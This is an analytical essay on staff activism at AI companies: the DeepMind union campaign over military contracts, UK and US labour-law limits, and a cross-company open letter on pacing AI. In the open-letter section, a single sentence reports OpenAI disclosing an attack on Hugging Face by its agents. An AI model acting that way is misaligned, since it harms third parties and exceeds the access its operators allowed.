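After staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google gave up the contract and promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and Nolan traces the union drive at DeepMind to that decision. Staff also objected to Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In 2024, Google dismissed American employees who had protested against the deal.

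In March 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In April, Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, including on classified networks. Over 580 Google staff, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reconsider, but he did not cancel the deal. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google says its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but that former staff doubt the company can check what happens on a classified network.

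The objectors had a weaker alternative to staying than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar agreements, so a researcher who left Google on principle had few large developers to join. Anthropic was the exception because it had refused to drop its own limits. There were also fewer objectors than in the Maven petition, which more than 4,000 employees signed when Google was much smaller.

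In May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members among DeepMind's London staff voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite, according to Computer Weekly. Recognition means that an employer agrees to negotiate with a union representing a group of staff, known as the bargaining unit. The 98 per cent figure covers only people who had already joined the CWU, and a Google spokesperson pointed out to Fortune (2026) that staff as a whole had not voted.

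Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that a ballot was expected later in the year. By August the two sides had clashed over which staff belonged in the bargaining unit.

Sofia Liguori, who helped organise the campaign, resigned in October before any ballot took place. She had co-organised a demonstration in February and used sick leave and holiday to stop work after the Pentagon announcement. She concluded that petitions were not enough and that "we should have gone on strike this year" (quoted in HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

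Research on ordinary firms suggests that a recognised union might have kept some of the objectors at DeepMind. In *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980), the economist Richard Freeman applied Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to American workers and found that union members were significantly less likely to leave their jobs. He attributed much of this to formal grievance procedures. Such procedures can settle disputes about overtime, but they would do little for an employee who thinks her employer is complicit in a war crime, unless she can use them to refuse the work.

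### What a British union could bargain over

DeepMind's organisers want an agreement that would let staff refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). Google's lawyers reply that staff can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

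Google is right about what the law can force it to do. If an employer refuses to recognise a union that has enough support, the union can apply for an order, but it covers only pay, hours and holidays. The two sides may agree to go further. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) lists "allocation of work or duties" among the subjects that a collective agreement can cover. A right to refuse military projects would fit under that heading, but a ban on Google signing military contracts would be a matter of business strategy. If Google agreed to such a right and then broke the agreement, the union could strike as a last resort but could not take Google to court, because most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only".

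British law protects strikers only if the strike concerns a trade dispute, which must relate mainly to matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), technicians threatened to stop a broadcast of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was a political protest, not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's organisers are asking for a term of this kind, though later judges have warned that a union can't turn a purely political dispute into a trade dispute just by drafting a clause.

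The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December. Steinhorn puts the bargaining unit at 1,200 people and writes that the union needs only a majority of the votes cast. If half of the unit voted, 301 votes would be enough, but a union backed by a quarter of the office could hardly make a credible strike threat. The organisers hope that more than half of the unit will vote.

Keen union members can badly misjudge their colleagues' support for a union. In November UK staff at Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3 per cent against recognising one, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). DeepMind's organisers have a different complaint and may do better. Unions also have a new legal right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British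 offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

The campaign has achieved more on speech than on military work. Google partly backed down over the lifetime ban on criticism, which Liguori had revealed, and by December it was considering removing the ban from existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn. Her account relies heavily on people who support the union, but it is plausible that Google would give way on speech first, because it would lose much less by deleting a clause than by cancelling a Pentagon contract.

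### Pacing the Frontier

DeepMind's staff could press only their own employer, and other companies were ready to take any contract that Google gave up. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, tried to solve this problem by bringing together staff of competing companies. It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,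 OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why a company might want this from a government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Anthropic might accept a six-month delay if OpenAI and Google did too, but if it delayed alone, it would lose customers and the others would carry on. The staff of one company can't solve this by pressuring their own managers.

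The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Outsiders can check the named signatories against public profiles, but they have to trust that the organisers confirmed where the anonymous ones worked. By early August the total had risen to 1,324, according to Willison. Two years earlier, all four serving OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names.

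Signing had become safer partly because managers agreed with the letter. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, among them OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day. An employee takes little risk by signing what her chief scientist has signed, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would defy their managers over a release.

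The companies also gave up little by endorsing the letter, because it set no date and no limit on training. On 28 August, a month later, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

### Anthropic staff who backed a departing colleague

Two serving Anthropic employees took a more personal risk in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns,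 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

A company can respond to criticism from one departing employee by suggesting that he was new, badly informed or bitter. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, but the support of two team leaders made that response much harder. They also still worked there and could lose their jobs, although Anthropic's executives had warned of similar dangers for years and neither team leader accused them of hiding a hazard or breaking a promise. Dismissing either team leader just before the stock market listing would also have drawn far more attention to what they had written.

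### What American law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Two evaluators who jointly ask for shorter shifts are covered, and so is one who speaks for the others. An employer that dismisses them for asking breaks the law, but they cannot sue under the act themselves. They have to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay.

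The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other staff on the employer's behalf. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Job titles don't decide who is excluded, but Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, so Anthropic could have argued that section 7 did not protect them. The people whose warnings the public takes most seriously are therefore among the least likely to be protected.

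The complaint must also concern the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that staff may appeal to legislators and the public, but added that at some point the connection with their working lives becomes too weak for the appeal to be protected. In 2004 the Board ruled against two nursing-home workers who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted for the patients and not to improve their own conditions. An evaluator who raises a concern for the public's sake is in much the same position.

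| Joint complaint by evaluators | Is it likely to be protected? |
|---|---|
| They have to work through the night before every release | Yes, because it concerns their hours |
| They have too little time for tests, and managers blame them when a model fails | Probably, because it concerns workload and discipline |
| The model could help someone to build a biological weapon | Probably not, because it concerns the public |

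Staff who write a letter about danger can improve their legal position by including a real complaint about their working conditions. A judge would probably consider the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, including the staff, too remote from their jobs to count as one. Even with such a complaint, staff could lose protection if they revealed trade secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court also let a television station dismiss technicians who had attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute.

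These rules may not protect the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. They acted together and appealed to the government, as *Eastex* allows, but they asked for international tools to slow AI rather than for better working conditions. They might argue that automated research threatens their own jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made the question less urgent because those companies could hardly punish people for signing it.

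### Whether scarce staff hold the real power

Liguori believes that staff have leverage over AI developers. She told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need people to maintain them continuously and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". DeepMind's staff say that the company worries about losing people and has not made layoffs for years. The revolt at OpenAI supports her general claim, but it involved about nine-tenths of the company, and smaller groups are easier to replace.

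Zeki estimates that DeepMind was still hiring people faster than it lost them in 2026. If 50 objectors resigned, it could probably replace them within months, though it would lose some of their knowledge. It would also choose the replacements from people who knew about the Pentagon deal and applied anyway. Repeated resignations on principle could therefore leave a company with staff who are less and less likely to object. A threat to resign gives staff the most leverage before anyone carries it out, and it works best when so many people make it that the company could not replace them before its next release.

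AI systems that do research may weaken staff's bargaining power more than rival recruits can. If people do 80 per cent of a developer's research, a strike by half of them stops 40 per cent of it. If AI systems do 80 per cent and people do the rest, the same strike stops only 10 per cent. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that this is a reason to unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable. But somebody still has to check the AI systems' work. If only six people could approve it, they could stop more research by refusing than hundreds of strikers could today, unless managers let an AI system approve it instead.

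Staff with a lot of equity may refuse to join a strike. If a strike lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent, an evaluator with shares worth $3 million would lose $150,000, and a colleague with $30 million would lose $1.5 million. The richer colleague can more easily live without a salary, but she has ten times as much money at stake in keeping the company's troubles private. The conflict of interest is milder at DeepMind, where staff hold shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's share price depends mostly on advertising, cloud computing and other businesses that a strike in London would barely affect. At OpenAI in 2023, however, equity gave staff a reason to join the revolt.

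Safety staff may have little leverage when they act without the rest of the company. They are a small minority of employees, and much of their work is finding reasons to delay a release. If evaluators refused to test a model, managers in a hurry might release it untested. California's SB 53 makes this riskier for a large developer that has promised the test in its published safety framework. Without such a promise, evaluators would need the support of capability researchers, who can delay a model by refusing to train it.
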